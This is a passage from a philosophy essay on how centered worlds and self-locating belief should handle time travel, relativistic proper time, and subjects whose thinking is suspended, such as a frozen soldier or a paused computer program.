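Kim and Sakon keep the overlap condition and use both times to locate the part. Slightly simplified, their definition is that x is an instantaneous temporal part of y at (t, p) if and only if

- x is a part of y that exists at external time t and at moment p of y's personal time;
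- x exists only at t, and at only one moment of its own personal time;
- x overlaps every part of y that exists at (t, p).

Suppose the sitting Marty is ten and the standing one is forty. Both are temporal parts of Marty at the same date, but at different ages. The sum of the two is too large to be part of Marty at either age, so it doesn't count. In the supermarket case, the definition gives young Perry at (d, p₁) and old Perry at (d, p₂).

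Lewis used stages to define personal time. Kim and Sakon describe their proposal as a reversal of his view, since they use personal time to define temporal parts. Their definition would be circular if personal time depended on temporal parts, so they leave "is a moment in the personal time of" undefined, as Gilmore does. They explain the order of these moments by causal relations between physical or mental events inside the object, and they don't treat those events as temporal parts.

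The definition still seems to assume part of what it should explain. Both bodies exist at d, and both belong to Perry's life as a whole. To exclude the sum because it is larger than Perry at p₁, we must already know that only the young body belongs to Perry at p₁. Someone who begins with moments of personal time may accept this assumption, but then the definition relies on a prior match between moments and bodies, and that match is what distinguishes young Perry from old Perry.

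### Putting personal time in the center

A simpler repair keeps the persisting person in the center and replaces the external time with a personal time. Old Perry has more memories and less hair than young Perry, and he comes later in Perry's personal time. The two centers are therefore (Perry, p₁) and (Perry, p₂), where c(p₁) = c(p₂) = d. This change loses no information, since we can still work out the date from either personal time, but the date d doesn't determine which personal time we mean.

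This should appeal to endurantists, who already use personal time to explain how one person can sit and stand on the same date. *Self visitation, traveler time and non-contradiction* criticizes solutions of this kind, on which the sitter and the stander are strictly the same person. Kim and Sakon discuss one such criticism by the philosopher John Carroll. Lewis allowed us to give personal times to events around a traveler as well as to the traveler's own stages. While Marty sits, his older self's standing is one of the events around him, so it apparently happens at the same moment of his personal time. Marty would then sit and stand at the same personal time, which is the contradiction personal time was supposed to remove.

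The same reasoning would create a problem for (Perry, p₁), because old Perry is nearby and spills nothing while young Perry spills sugar. Kim and Sakon answer that nothing exists at the personal time of anything else. On their view, even Marty's hand has its own personal time and shares only an external time with Marty. This is a serious drawback, since it rules out Lewis's remark that Caesar will die "soon" in a traveler's personal time. A theory of centers doesn't need so strong a claim. It can use p₁ to pick out young Perry and then use c(p₁) to determine what else is going on, such as whether the department meeting has started.

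Liao's own objection to personal time concerns a different kind of life. He imagines a world whose external time has no beginning or end, and whose only inhabitant exists throughout and feels the same pain at every instant. Intuitively this person has many stages, but no memories accumulate and no hair grows, so Lewis's definition has no pattern of change to match with that of an ordinary life. Liao concludes that personal time can't pick out any one of the stages.

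A causal definition of personal time does better here, because it doesn't depend on change. Wasserman uses it to order the stages of an electron that never changes, and it can order the sufferer's stages in the same way if his pain at each stage depends on his pain at earlier ones. Without that dependence, it is doubtful that one person lasts through all the stages.

But this causal order isn't enough to answer Liao. It doesn't settle how far apart any two stages are, and it doesn't single out a stage, because the series has no first member to count from and each stage has endless pain on both sides. If we moved every label an hour along, the labels would fit the causal order just as well.

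External time has the same difficulty. Suppose we try to pick out a stage as (the sufferer, t = 5 hours). Calendars count from some event, but nothing in this world happens at one time and not at others, so there is no event from which to count the five hours. We could choose an arbitrary instant as zero if we held that instants are distinct even when nothing we could describe distinguishes them. But then we could hardly object to treating stages the same way and numbering them from an arbitrary zero.

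External time still has one advantage. If it exists independently of change, there is a fact about whether two of the sufferer's stages are an hour or a year apart. Lewis's definition can't recover that fact in a world without change, and a causal order doesn't include it. Kim and Sakon's pairs have the same problem if read literally. Kim and Sakon explain existing at a moment of one's personal time as having undergone a certain amount of change since some earlier moment. The sufferer undergoes no change, so only the external time in each pair would distinguish his stages.

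So Liao's case is a good objection to the claim that every life has exactly one personal time, apart from the choice of zero, but a weaker objection to using personal time in a theory of belief. Giving young and old Perry the same center leads to a wrong answer about which of them is making a mess, but if we give all the sufferer's stages the same center, it is hard to find any belief of his that we would get wrong. His state of mind and his surroundings never change, so whatever he believes about himself is either true at every stage or false at every stage. The only exceptions would be beliefs in which he somehow picks out one instant by name.

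### A recipe for counterexamples

Liao thinks his cases have a common source. Each account he rejects specifies a center by listing some of the features a subject could have, such as a place, a date or an identity. We can construct a counterexample by describing two possible subjects who share every listed feature but differ in one that isn't listed. The account assigns both subjects the same center, even though a belief could be true of one and false of the other.

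The ghost shows that a place and a date aren't enough to specify a center, and the two Perrys show that a person and a date aren't enough. Combining all three, as (i, x, y, z, t), isn't enough either, because Liao has the ghost travel back in time and occupy exactly the same place as its younger self. Young Ghost and Old Ghost are the same persisting ghost at the same place and date, so they would still share a center.

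Personal time would separate these two, but the recipe also produces a case against (person, external time, personal time). Suppose a person divides like an amoeba, and we count both of the resulting people as him. Just after the division, they have the same date and personal time. If one is in the kitchen and the other in the garden, "I am in the kitchen" is true for only one of them. We could deny that both are him, but we would then need a theory of personal identity to say what someone in the kitchen believes.

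The recipe assumes that features independent of one another can be freely recombined across possible worlds. (Being red and being colored aren't independent, since nothing can be red without being colored.) A philosopher can block particular cases by denying that two things can share a place or that anyone can visit a younger self, but Liao notes that not everyone who uses centered worlds will accept such denials.

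He sees two ways to stop the recipe from working. One is to list every feature a subject could have, so that two subjects who match on the whole list can't differ in some further feature. But this conflicts with Lewis's view of properties as sets of possible individuals. If features are properties in this sense, we need individuals to say what the features are and features to say which individuals there are. Someone who likes the exhaustive list could adopt a different view of properties, deny that features are properties, or accept the circle and hope to learn something from it.

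The world of constant pain is also a problem for the exhaustive list. The sufferer's stages differ only in when they occur. If the list leaves out dates, the stages all share one center. If it includes dates, it relies on instants that differ only in their dates. Liao used this case against personal time to keep the stages separate, so he can't treat merging them as harmless here.

The other solution is to stop specifying centers by their features. For Lewis, even a set with a single member is a property, so each individual has a property that belongs to it alone. Liao uses these "identity" properties to pick out centers and calls the result the primitive identification account. Two individuals can't share such a property, so the recipe can't be applied. The account doesn't help us decide what makes two individuals distinct.

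Liao prefers this account, though he says the choice depends on one's other commitments. He gives two reasons not to worry about how little it explains. The first is that philosophers can still write centers as people and times, as long as they treat these as rough indications of which individual they mean. That seems right, and it explains why the usual triple works so well outside time travel stories. The second is that we should expect some mystery, since the supermarket example showed that no list of features can replace knowing who one is.

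The second reason is less convincing. Lewis's two gods are easy to tell apart by their mountains, and neither god could learn which one he is from a complete and unmysterious account of what makes them two. So the supermarket example gives us no particular reason to expect the difference between individuals to be mysterious.

### Stages as centers

Liao also considers making the subject in the center a stage and treating stages as basic. Young Perry and old Perry are different stages, so they have different centers, and so do any two stages of the sufferer. Liao worries that this explains no more than treating centers themselves as basic, and that it seems to commit everyone who uses centered worlds to temporal parts. It also makes the time coordinate redundant, which Liao takes as a sign that philosophers who include both a person and a time in the center have something else in mind.

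He argues, however, that Lewis held something close to this view. In *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), Lewis writes that a continuing person has beliefs at a time by having a stage at that time with those beliefs. The possible individuals that make up the contents of belief are therefore stages. Elsewhere, Lewis remarked that centered worlds differ little from the possible individuals they present. Since he thought that each individual exists in only one world, choosing a stage settles both the world and the time, and a center needs no coordinates.

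Lewis's paper on time travel supports this reading. He says that a traveler who talks to himself has "two different complete stages located at the same time at different places," and adds that neither stage is all of the traveler that exists at that time. So his stages aren't temporal parts by Sider's definition, although he sometimes uses the two terms interchangeably. His joint definition of a person and that person's personal time also begins with a collection of stages. If he had needed personal time to define a stage, as Kim and Sakon do to define a temporal part, he would have reintroduced the circularity he was trying to avoid.

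The evidence that Lewis took the difference between stages to be basic is weaker. Liao relies largely on the fact that Lewis, who was very systematic, never explained what makes one stage different from another. Lewis also denied that he was reducing persons to something more basic, and said that whatever "more basic" meant, he didn't think it meant "smaller". Liao thinks Lewis was hesitating over the word "basic" and not over stages. That is plausible, but an argument from what Lewis didn't write can't settle the matter.

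Endurantists can adopt much of this view without accepting temporal parts. Liao mentions a proposal by Andy Egan, who treats the predicaments a persisting person could be in as basic. Only young Perry's predicament includes a torn sack, and the same man can be in both predicaments at d.

*Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability* (2020) uses stages in this way, assigning self-locating probabilities to pairs of a world and a time-slice of an individual, with no separate time coordinate. If "time-slice" means a complete stage, as it does for Lewis, then an amnesiac Perry can be 70 percent confident that he is the older man and 30 percent confident that he is the younger one, even if he is certain of the date. If it means a temporal part in Sider's sense, Perry has only one slice at d, so he couldn't divide his confidence.

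If stages are the centers, external time and personal time are both facts about a center, like its location or mood. Here t(s) is the external time of stage s, and p(s) is its personal time. "It is noon" is true at the stages where t(s) is noon. "I have lived for forty years of personal time" is true at the stages where p(s) is forty years after birth. Young and old Perry have the same t(s) but different p(s), and they are two centers whichever time is used. Either time can label a subject's stages as long as no two of those stages have the same value for it.

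But a set of stages has no order or spacing of its own, so we still need a clock to say which stage comes next in a life or to give equal credence to equal stretches of that life.

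## Is there a single external time to use?

So far, external time has meant whatever a good clock in the surrounding world reads. This assumes either that a world's good clocks agree or that there is a fact about which of them is right. According to special relativity, clocks in perfect working order can disagree, and on the standard interpretation none of them is the true clock. Wasserman thinks this is a problem for Lewis, because a traveler's personal time can't differ from "time itself" if the world as a whole has no such time. In lecture notes on time travel from the London School of Economics, Bryan Roberts calls external time a fiction.

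### A round trip at 0.8 of the speed of light

Suppose a woman leaves Earth at the start of 2100, travels to a star four light-years away at 0.8 times the speed of light, and immediately returns at the same speed. By Earth clocks, each leg takes 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5 years, so she gets home at the start of 2110. The ship's clock has advanced only six years, so she has aged six years while her twin brother on Earth has aged ten.

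According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Time*, Einstein held that two correct clocks can easily lose their synchrony if they go on different journeys. Newton would have concluded that one of the clocks was faulty. Physicists have measured this loss of synchrony on a very small scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Time Travel* (2024) cites measurements Hafele and Keating published in 1972, using atomic clocks they had flown around the world.

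Relativity doesn't support treating Earth time as the real time and the ship's clock as slow. The date on Earth when the traveler turns around depends on which events on Earth happen at the same time as the turn. That depends on a reference frame, which is a way of assigning times and places to events from the standpoint of some steady motion. In Earth's frame, five years have passed at home and it is the start of 2105. In the frame of the outbound ship, Earth is moving, so its clocks run slow. Three years have passed on the ship and only 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 years on Earth, which makes it October 2101 there. In the frame of the returning ship, it is already March 2108 on Earth.

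How long the whole trip takes also depends on the frame. It lasts ten years in Earth's frame, but sixteen years and eight months in the frame of someone who keeps going outward at the ship's original speed. The laws of physics are the same in every such frame, so they give no reason to prefer any of these answers.

The order of two events is the same in every frame if a signal no faster than light could get from one to the other. Light that leaves Earth at the start of 2101 reaches the star just as the traveler turns around, and light that leaves the star at that moment reaches Earth at the start of 2109. Events on Earth before 2101 are therefore earlier than the turn in every frame, and events from 2109 on are later. For events on Earth in the eight years between, the order depends on the frame. For two people on opposite sides of the Earth, the corresponding interval is less than a tenth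 of a second, so Perry's professor can ignore it when he wonders whether the meeting down the hall is starting now.

Conitzer (2020) explains in *The Personalized A-Theory of Time and Perspective* that some philosophers add absolute simultaneity to the physics by supposing that one frame is special and that its times are the real ones. This is consistent with the evidence, but it is unclear how anyone could find out which frame is special. That makes the view a poor basis for a theory of belief. If "it is 2105" were about the time in a hidden special frame, a traveler who could see an accurate Earth calendar might have no idea whether her belief was true.

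### Proper time

Physicists call what the ship's clock measures its proper time, which is the time that an ideal clock records along its own path through spacetime. Valente (2013), in *The flow of time in the theory of relativity*, traces the definition to Hermann Minkowski's work of 1908. With time in years and distance in light-years, the proper time τ along a straight leg of a journey is given by

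τ² = t² − x²,

where t is the time the leg takes and x is the distance it covers, both in the same frame. In Earth's frame, each leg takes five years and covers four light-years, so τ = √(25 − 16) = 3, and the round trip comes to six. In the frame of the outbound ship, the first leg takes three years and covers no distance, because the ship is at rest in that frame, so again τ = 3. Frames disagree about t and x but always agree about τ. For a path that curves, we divide it into tiny straight pieces and add up their proper times.

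The brother on Earth covers no distance in Earth's frame, so his proper time is ten years. The six years and the ten years are therefore the same kind of quantity, measured along different paths between the same two events. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this with two cities that are 800 kilometers apart by the main highway and 1,200 by the coast road. Unlike with roads, the detour here is the shorter route, because of the minus sign in the formula.

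Gravity also affects proper time, and it can offset the effect of speed. Conitzer mentions an orbit, about half the Earth's radius above the surface, where the two effects cancel and astronauts age at the same rate as people on the ground.

### Is the twin a time traveler?

Wasserman denies that the traveling twin is a time traveler in Lewis's sense. Lewis requires a discrepancy between a traveler's personal time and external time. The twins' case instead involves a discrepancy between the proper times of two people who took different paths, and neither proper time is external time.

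Other philosophers count the same journey as time travel. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Time Travel* states Lewis's definition in terms of time "as measured in the surrounding world", and gives the example of Jane, whose spaceship journey takes one hour by her own clock and two by the clock at home. Kutach (2013), in *Time Travel and Time Machines*, suggests that personal time could track the rate of fundamental physical processes, and concludes that time travel to the future uncontroversially exists. Both use clocks at home as the standard. That is sensible for a traveler who is coming home, but it still means choosing a point of view, and Lewis meant external time to be independent of anyone's point of view.

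Wasserman considers several replies for Lewis. One is that time travel of Lewis's kind could happen in possible worlds without relativity. Lewis allowed that a world with time travel might differ fundamentally from ours. But this reply leaves out the journeys that relativity seems to permit in our own world. Lewis could also revise his definition, or deny that the twin is a time traveler. Wasserman finds it more plausible that our use of "time travel" is too loose to settle the matter, and that nothing important depends on it.

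That seems right about the phrase, but it doesn't help with centers. Whatever we call the trip, anyone who includes an external time in the twin's center at the star has to choose a number, and 2101, 2105 and 2108 are all available.

Daniels argues that Lewis's conception can't straightforwardly handle relativistic cases, and asks whether we can adapt it to do so while keeping it usable for stories that don't mention physics. His method of calibrating bodily processes, described earlier, measures personal time. If the twin comes back having grown and digested as much as she would have in six years at home, her personal time is six years. But the method doesn't determine which external time to compare these six years with.

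One could finish the repair by changing what "external time" means in Lewis's account of ordinary people. Lewis arranges their stages by date, but on Earth this is nearly the same as arranging them by each person's own proper time. We could define personal time as the assignment of coordinates that gives a life the patterns ordinary lives show relative to their proper time. On this definition the twin's personal and proper times match, so she isn't a time traveler, as Wasserman holds. Someone who leaps from 1985 to 1955 still counts as a time traveler, because personal time puts the stages on both sides of the leap in one order, and no continuous path connects the two sides.

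### Ten years, six years and four years

The twin's personal time matches her proper time. Relativity affects all the processes on board together, so her watch, her digestion and her thoughts all advance by six years. One might go further and identify personal time with proper time. Salmon (2017), in *From Time to Time*, lists "proper" and "personal" among the many names for the traveler's own time, and Marques (2026), in *Is it Time Travel?*, says that internal time would match proper time in any relativistic scenario.

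A subject whose processes can stop separately is different. Suppose the believer on the ship is a computer, and the crew switches it off for two of the ship's six years. When it gets home, ten years have passed by Earth clocks and six by the ship's, and the computer has done four years' worth of processing. We can separate the two reasons for the gap between ten and four by using a method of Conitzer's. He multiplies the number of mental operations per second of ship time by the number of ship seconds per Earth second. For the computer this gives

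4/10 = 4/6 × 6/10.

The factor 4/6 comes from the time the computer spent switched off, and would be the same if the computer had spent those six years on Earth. The factor 6/10 comes from the ship's path, and would be the same if the computer had run throughout or had not been aboard.

Whether the computer's personal time is four years or six depends on how we treat subjects that are switched off. Its proper time is six years on any view, since a clock attached to its case would have kept running. Proper time depends only on an object's path through spacetime, so even Wasserman's unchanging electron has one, though it has no memories, digestion or other pattern of life. Proper time also provides a definite amount of time between any two stages on a continuous path, which a purely causal account of personal time does not.

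Proper time fails in some stories that personal time was meant to handle. If a traveler vanishes in one century and appears in another, there is no path across the gap to measure. Roberts points out that a path that curves around toward the past must at some point run sideways, covering distance in no time, which requires infinite speed. The formula breaks down at that point because t² − x² is negative. Lewis's traveler can travel in either way and still have a personal time, as long as her stages fit together in the right way.

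In an example from Conitzer, a woman on a lifelong voyage must choose between two ships that will orbit different massive bodies. Neither ship will ever communicate with Earth or with the other again. Her life would last longer by Earth clocks on the second ship, but she would live through the same events on either. Conitzer argues that she has little reason to prefer one over the other. This is a convincing argument against giving Earth time much weight, but it doesn't decide between proper time and processing, because her remaining life contains the same amount of each on both ships.

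### What a center needs

A center has to identify a situation, which doesn't require a clock for the whole world. The twin's turn at the star is one point on her path. Its coordinates are five years and four light-years in Earth's frame, and three years and zero light-years in the outbound ship's frame, but both describe the same point. Quine's recipe, which centers a world on a spacetime point, therefore still works in relativity if we take the center to be the point itself rather than its coordinates in one frame. We could also name the subject and a proper time, as in (the twin, 3 years after departure), which identifies the same point in every frame.

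These recipes also work for people who are unsure about physics. A scientist in 1905 who was undecided between Newton and Einstein had to treat both worlds with a single external time and worlds without one as possible. If every center included a universal time, he couldn't have been located in the second kind of world. But he would have had a path and a position on it in both kinds.

Dennis Dieks, whose view Valente develops, defends a similar idea about the flow of time, in which each path has its own "now" and there is no universal one. His main reason is that observation is local. Events too far away for light to have reached us can't affect what we observe, so our experiences would be the same whichever of those events we counted as simultaneous with us. Dieks still has to restrict how the "nows" of different paths fit together, so that an event that has already happened to one object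 is never in the future of another object it has affected. A theory of centers doesn't need this restriction, because it describes what one subject believes at one point and doesn't need to specify which point everyone else has reached.

Conitzer also prefers a local "now", but he attaches it to a stage of a person, because a small region of spacetime could contain both a time traveler and his younger self. The two would still differ in proper time.

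Relativity also preserves the order of a subject's own stages. Because no one travels faster than light, the twin's thoughts on the way out come before her thoughts on the way back in every frame. Relativity raises a problem only when a belief connects her with something far away. When she turns around and thinks "my brother is asleep now" or "it is 2105", no position on her own path makes the thought true or false.

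Such beliefs need a convention. People on Earth already use one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nearly all countries accept the time of a standard clock at Greenwich, which they treat as stationary, although nature has no universal clock. If the ship keeps Earth time, we can write the date at the traveler's personal time p as

c(p) = the start of 2100 + 5p/3,

which gives 2105 when p is three years and 2110 when p is six. On another convention the function c would be different, and "it is 2105" would be true at a different point on her path. Once she has settled on a convention, she can be right or wrong about the date in the ordinary way, for instance if she has lost count of the days. But the center itself doesn't have to contain the date.

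### Gödel's universe

In 1949 Kurt Gödel found a solution to the equations of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, in which no single time can be defined for the whole universe, even by convention. A traveler there could fly an ordinary rocket forward on a suitable course and arrive in her own past without ever vanishing or turning back in time. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares her to someone who travels steadily west around the Earth and arrives east of where she started. It adds that external time "loses its grip" in such a universe, so Lewis's definition has trouble with a journey that clearly seems to be time travel.

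In the twin's case, the difficulty is choosing among the many ways to divide spacetime into successive moments in special relativity. Gödel's universe can't be divided this way at all. If it could, the rocket would always be moving to later moments, yet it would eventually reach one it had already left, which is impossible.

Kutach reconstructs Gödel's argument from this. People in such a universe could behave just as we do and would report the same experience of passing time, although their world has no series of universal moments. Gödel concluded that time doesn't objectively pass. Kutach finds the argument ineffective, partly because someone could hold that time passes without holding that spacetime divides into universal moments. But these people are also a good test for theories of centers. They would wonder whether they were late for lunch and be relieved when a headache was over, so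 a theory of self-locating belief should apply to them. A theory that required a universal time would give them no centers. The traveler's proper time, however, keeps increasing all the way around her loop, so it distinguishes her arrival from the years she lived through before it.

They could also keep a calendar if it covered a small enough region. Fano and Macchia (2016) use a related idea to defend Lewis in *A physical interpretation of Lewis' discrepancy between personal and external time*. They argue that his definition still works in some universes where paths that loop into the past occur only in certain regions, such as those around some black holes. They conclude that the character of time depends on the scale we consider, and that time isn't one thing throughout the world. A traveler who came out of such a region could compare her watch with the calendar outside and find that she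 had arrived before she left.

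## Does personal time pass while a subject is suspended?

A computer's proper time keeps increasing while the computer is off, but it is harder to say whether its personal time does too. The same question arises for people in suspended animation, whose minds have stopped.

### The soldier and the slow traveler

Wasserman approaches the question through two fictional characters. Captain America, a soldier in the Marvel films, crashes into the Arctic in the 1940s, spends nearly 70 years in ice, and wakes up largely unchanged. H. G. Wells's time traveler sits in his machine and watches the world speed past, with thousands of years going by outside in less than a day of his own time. Most people would call only Wells's character a time traveler.

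The two men might look alike to someone outside. Suppose Wells's traveler covers 3,000 years in one day of his own time. Each of his seconds then lasts nearly thirteen days outside, so a visitor who watched him from morning to night wouldn't see him finish a blink.

Captain America's digestion and hair growth practically stopped while he was frozen, so on Lewis's functional definition, almost no personal time passed for him during decades of external time. Both men therefore seem to count as time travelers.

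Wasserman's causal definition may give a better answer about Captain America, although it relies on the undefined notion of causal distance. Captain America's body is in the ice throughout, and each of its stages depends on earlier ones, so perhaps the causal distance is 70 years, which would remove the discrepancy. But Wells's traveler is also in his machine throughout. By the same reasoning, the causal distance across his journey would be thousands of years, and he wouldn't be a time traveler either.

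Some philosophers would accept that the two men belong together. *On forward time travel* (2024) treats cryosleep as the paradigm of one kind of time travel, in which someone reaches the future at an abnormal rate. Bernstein reacts the opposite way to a milder case. If she slowed her bodily processes and aged ten times more slowly than everyone else, Lewis's definition would make her a time traveler. She counts this against the definition, because she would seem instead to have found a very good anti-aging treatment. Wasserman would prefer to find a relevant difference between the soldier and the traveler, and he draws on a suggestion in Lewis's correspondence.

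### The letter to Bennett

Jonathan Bennett commented on Lewis's time travel paper when Lewis read it at an American Philosophical Association meeting in March 1976. Bennett expanded his comments and sent them to Lewis, who replied by letter on 29 March 1977, according to the University of Manchester's page on the letter. A passage from the reply first appeared in Wasserman's book *Paradoxes of Time Travel*. In his review of the book, John Carroll welcomes the passage because he had often wondered what Lewis would have said about freezing and thawing.

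Lewis was unsure whether a functional analysis of personal time would produce any discrepancy with external time for a suspended subject. His reason was that cryogenic procedures "slow down different processes to different degrees" and leave the rates of fundamental atomic processes unchanged.

These two observations support different conclusions. Suppose the cold slows a man's digestion by a factor of a thousand and his nerve signals by a factor of a million, but doesn't affect his atoms. Over 70 years, his digestion advances by about 26 days, his nerve signals by about 37 minutes and his atoms by the full 70 years. No assignment of coordinates restores the usual speeds of all these processes, so on Lewis's definition the man's time in the ice would have no definite length in personal time. The point about atoms suggests instead that its length is 70 years.

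Wasserman develops the second conclusion. If personal time follows the most fundamental processes, Captain America's personal time matches calendar time even while he is frozen. If Wells's machine slows every physical process, its passenger's personal time passes more slowly than calendar time, as it does for the twin who travels near the speed of light. Maslen's imaginary watch would probably give the same results. An atomic clock that kept working in the ice would record 70 years, while one in Wells's machine would record less than a day.

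Bernstein reports that Lewis denied that slowed aging is time travel, but nothing in the quoted passage is that firm. The passage also doesn't explain why atoms should matter more than everything else. Atoms behave regularly in ordinary lives, so their behavior belongs among the patterns, but most of the patterns Lewis mentions in print would stop while the subject was frozen.

Measuring personal time by a subject's atoms gives the answer people want about who is a time traveler, but it is less attractive in a theory of belief. Captain America's atoms vibrated for 70 years while he formed and revised no beliefs, and the atoms in a corpse measure time equally well.

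### Sleep

A measure of personal time based on mental processes has to allow for sleep, when people store few new memories. If personal time passed only as memories accumulated, a woman of sixty who had slept dreamlessly for eight hours a night would be forty, and she would have skipped into the future more than 20,000 times on Lewis's definition of time travel. A night with a dream she remembered, an exception Maslen mentions, would last longer than a night without one.

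Lewis's full definition avoids this result because hair grows and food digests overnight. The definition also compares each life with ordinary lives, in which memories accumulate for about sixteen hours and then mostly stop for eight. A person's memories also fit this pattern better if we assign the night eight hours of personal time than if we assign it none.

This works only for a typical night. If someone sleeps dreamlessly for twelve hours instead of eight, the pattern of her memories doesn't show the extra four, and we have to look at her hair growth or digestion. Neither memory nor the body helps much with Captain America, because he forms no memories and his bodily processes stop while he is frozen, and ordinary lives contain no 70-year pauses.

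### A program saved for a year

Suppose the believer is a computer program. Its operator saves its complete state after its millionth step and switches off the machine. A year later she loads the saved state, and the program continues with step 1,000,001. To ask what happened to the program during the year, we need to distinguish the hardware, the stored data and the computation.

The hardware keeps changing. The atoms in the disk vibrate at their usual rate, the materials age, and a battery-powered clock on the circuit board may keep track of the date. The stored data, a pattern of ones and zeros, stay the same unless something damages the file. The file's stages still have a causal order, like those of Wasserman's unchanging electron, because its state in December depends partly on its state in June. The computation doesn't advance, so its step count (the number of operations it has carried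 out) remains at a million.

Lewis's reasoning in the letter would imply that a year of personal time passes for the program, because atomic processes continue in its hardware. But this reasoning fits Captain America better, because his atoms belong to the body that thinks before and after he is frozen. If the program's operator copied the file to a new disk in July and melted the old one, the atoms used to measure personal time in the first half of the year would not be the ones used in the second half.

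She could also store the file in a beam of light, by sending it to a mirror half a light-year away and loading it when it came back a year later by Earth clocks. Each leg covers half a light-year in half a year, so the proper time along it is √(0.5² − 0.5²) = 0. If we measured the program's personal time by the proper time of whatever physically carried it, a year would pass on the disk and no time in the beam, although the program would resume in the same state either way.

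Maslen discusses the related possibility that, if the mind is the software of the brain, a time machine could store a traveler's mind as a program during a journey that takes personal time. It isn't clear what would make the journey take personal time for a program that was only stored, because none of the patterns in Maslen's solely mental definition would advance. The program would have to run during the journey, or we would have to count the machine's personal time as the program's.

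The functional definition has a further problem if, like Gilmore, we compare a thing with typical members of its kind. Freezing is rare among people, so 70 years in the ice are abnormal for a person. But operators routinely save and reload programs. If every program of some kind stopped each evening and resumed each morning, these stops would be as normal as sleep, and the reasoning that counted the sleeper's eight hours as personal time would count the programs' nights too. How much personal time passed for one program would then depend on how people usually treated other programs of its kind. That seems strange, and it is a reason to prefer a measure based on what the program itself does.

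### Evidence of a year nobody lived through

A subject can't notice its own suspension while it lasts. Aristotle mentioned a fable about people who slept among the heroes in Sardinia and, when they woke, joined the earlier "now" to the later one and left out the interval between them. Shoemaker's *Time Without Change* (1969) quotes this passage and then describes a world whose inhabitants could know about the intervals they had missed.

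As far as its inhabitants know, all the matter in this world lies in three regions, A, B and C. From time to time, one region undergoes a "local freeze", during which every process in it stops, including radioactive decay. When the freeze ends, visitors from the other regions find that a glass of beer poured a year earlier still has its foam. A man who was mid-sentence when the freeze began finishes his sentence, and neither he nor his listeners notice a break.

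To someone who was looking into another region when the freeze began, saplings there seem to turn into mature trees in an instant, and people seem to vanish or appear out of nowhere. The inhabitants of the frozen region might at first refuse to believe that they had been unconscious for a year. Shoemaker thinks they would come to accept it after hearing reports from other regions, and especially after watching those regions freeze in turn.

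These freezes are more extreme than Captain America's. Because even atomic processes stop, the reasoning in Lewis's letter no longer distinguishes the frozen man from Wells's traveler. If personal time follows fundamental processes, no personal time passes during the year for the man who finishes his sentence, and on Lewis's definition he has traveled a year into the future.

Shoemaker supposes that each freeze lasts exactly one year and that the inhabitants have found that region A freezes every third year, B every fourth and C every fifth. A and B therefore freeze together every twelfth year, A and C every fifteenth, and B and C every twentieth. Observers in the remaining region confirm this. Because 60 is the least common multiple of 3, 4 and 5, the schedule implies that everything freezes every sixtieth year. Nobody sees that happen, but Shoemaker argues that the inhabitants would have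 good reason to believe it.

A skeptic could say that the sixtieth year never occurs and that all three regions simply skip a freeze every fifty-nine years. The two hypotheses agree about how much time people in each region live through:

| Region | Frozen years in a 60-year cycle | Frozen years in a 59-year cycle | Years lived through on either hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 19 | 40 |
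| B | 15 | 14 | 45 |
| C | 12 | 11 | 48 |

So the dispute is entirely about external time. No inhabitant's memories, hair or digestion would differ if the skeptic were right.

Shoemaker prefers the 60-year hypothesis because it is simpler, and he changes the story to make the difference easier to see. Suppose freezes vary in length but always last more than six months, and that people find it harder to move their limbs before each one. The longer this sluggishness lasts, the longer the freeze. In some sixtieth year, the sluggishness might predict local freezes of seven months, even though they could have lasted at most four if there was no total freeze. The skeptic would have to add exceptions to both the six-month minimum and the link between sluggishness and length, which Shoemaker considers plainly ad hoc.

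Kierland, in *Time may pass even in a universe that doesn't change*, defends this kind of inference by analogy. The fact that no one ever observes a time when everyone is asleep is no reason to conclude that somebody is always awake. Warmbrod (2017), in *Time, change and time without change*, objects to Shoemaker's original argument because of how people measure time, but defends a revised version with the same conclusion.

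It is harder to explain what could end a total freeze. If the state of the world at the last moment of the freeze were enough to restart change, it would have been enough at the first moment too, since nothing had changed in between. Shoemaker replies that in such a world, staying in one state for a whole year might cause a change, although he admits we would never accept such a cause in our own world.

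Ordinary suspensions don't need one, because something outside the subject can end them, as when the ice melts or the operator loads the file. Evidence of the suspension also comes from outside. A program that resumes can read the date from the clock on the circuit board, but if the operator has reset that clock and removed every other trace of the year, the program can't tell that it was off.

This might make us wonder whether billions of changeless years have passed since lunch. Shoemaker answers that we can know such intervals don't occur, because the simplest explanation of what we observe doesn't include them. His answer is less reassuring for a program that knows its operator often saves and reloads it, because the best explanation of its history does include pauses.

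### Is there a center for every moment of the pause?

Suppose the program stops at external time a and resumes a year later at b. If its personal time p measures only its processing, then the external time is c(p) = p + k until the pause and c(p) = p + k + 1 year afterward. No value of p corresponds to a date between a and b. If we also give the paused stages a personal time, they must all share the value at which processing stopped, and we can't work out the date from that value.

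If the time in a center is external time, there is a center (w, i, t) for every moment t at which the subject i exists in world w. Captain America is therefore at different centers when he is frozen in the ice in 1950 and in 2000. "The war ended five years ago" is true at the first and false at the second, although he isn't thinking anything at either.

We should keep these extra centers, because Captain America has the property of being frozen in 1950 whether or not he can ascribe it to himself. If we remove every center at which the subject is suspended, "I am suspended now" is true at no center, so it has the same content as a contradiction. That seems wrong, since the content is true of a man in the ice even though he can't think it.

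Still, we lose little by leaving out centers at which the subject is suspended. Before the crash, Captain America could have feared that he would be frozen in 1950. We can represent this fear as the set of centers at which the subject is awake and is later frozen in 1950. And anyone who asks "What time is it now?" can rule out every moment at which he is suspended, because he couldn't ask it then.

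This assumes that a suspended subject believes nothing, which we might dispute, since we say that a sleeping professor believes the meeting starts at noon. But suppose the operator saves the program on March 1 in a state that it would express as "Today is March 1." If that state were a belief about the present throughout the pause, it would be false from March 2 onward. It seems better to judge the state only when it is active, in which case the program makes its mistake when it resumes and acts on the old date.

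### Existing throughout, or with a gap

The formula for c(p) during the program's pause would also describe a traveler who vanished at a and reappeared at b. Both subjects skip a year, but only the traveler is absent from the world during it. Gilmore's man, who lives one hour in 2015 and the next in 2050, would have the same two hours of personal time if he had spent the intervening years frozen. *On forward time travel* distinguishes the two cases by treating revival, in contrast to cryosleep, as the paradigm of instantaneous travel to the future.

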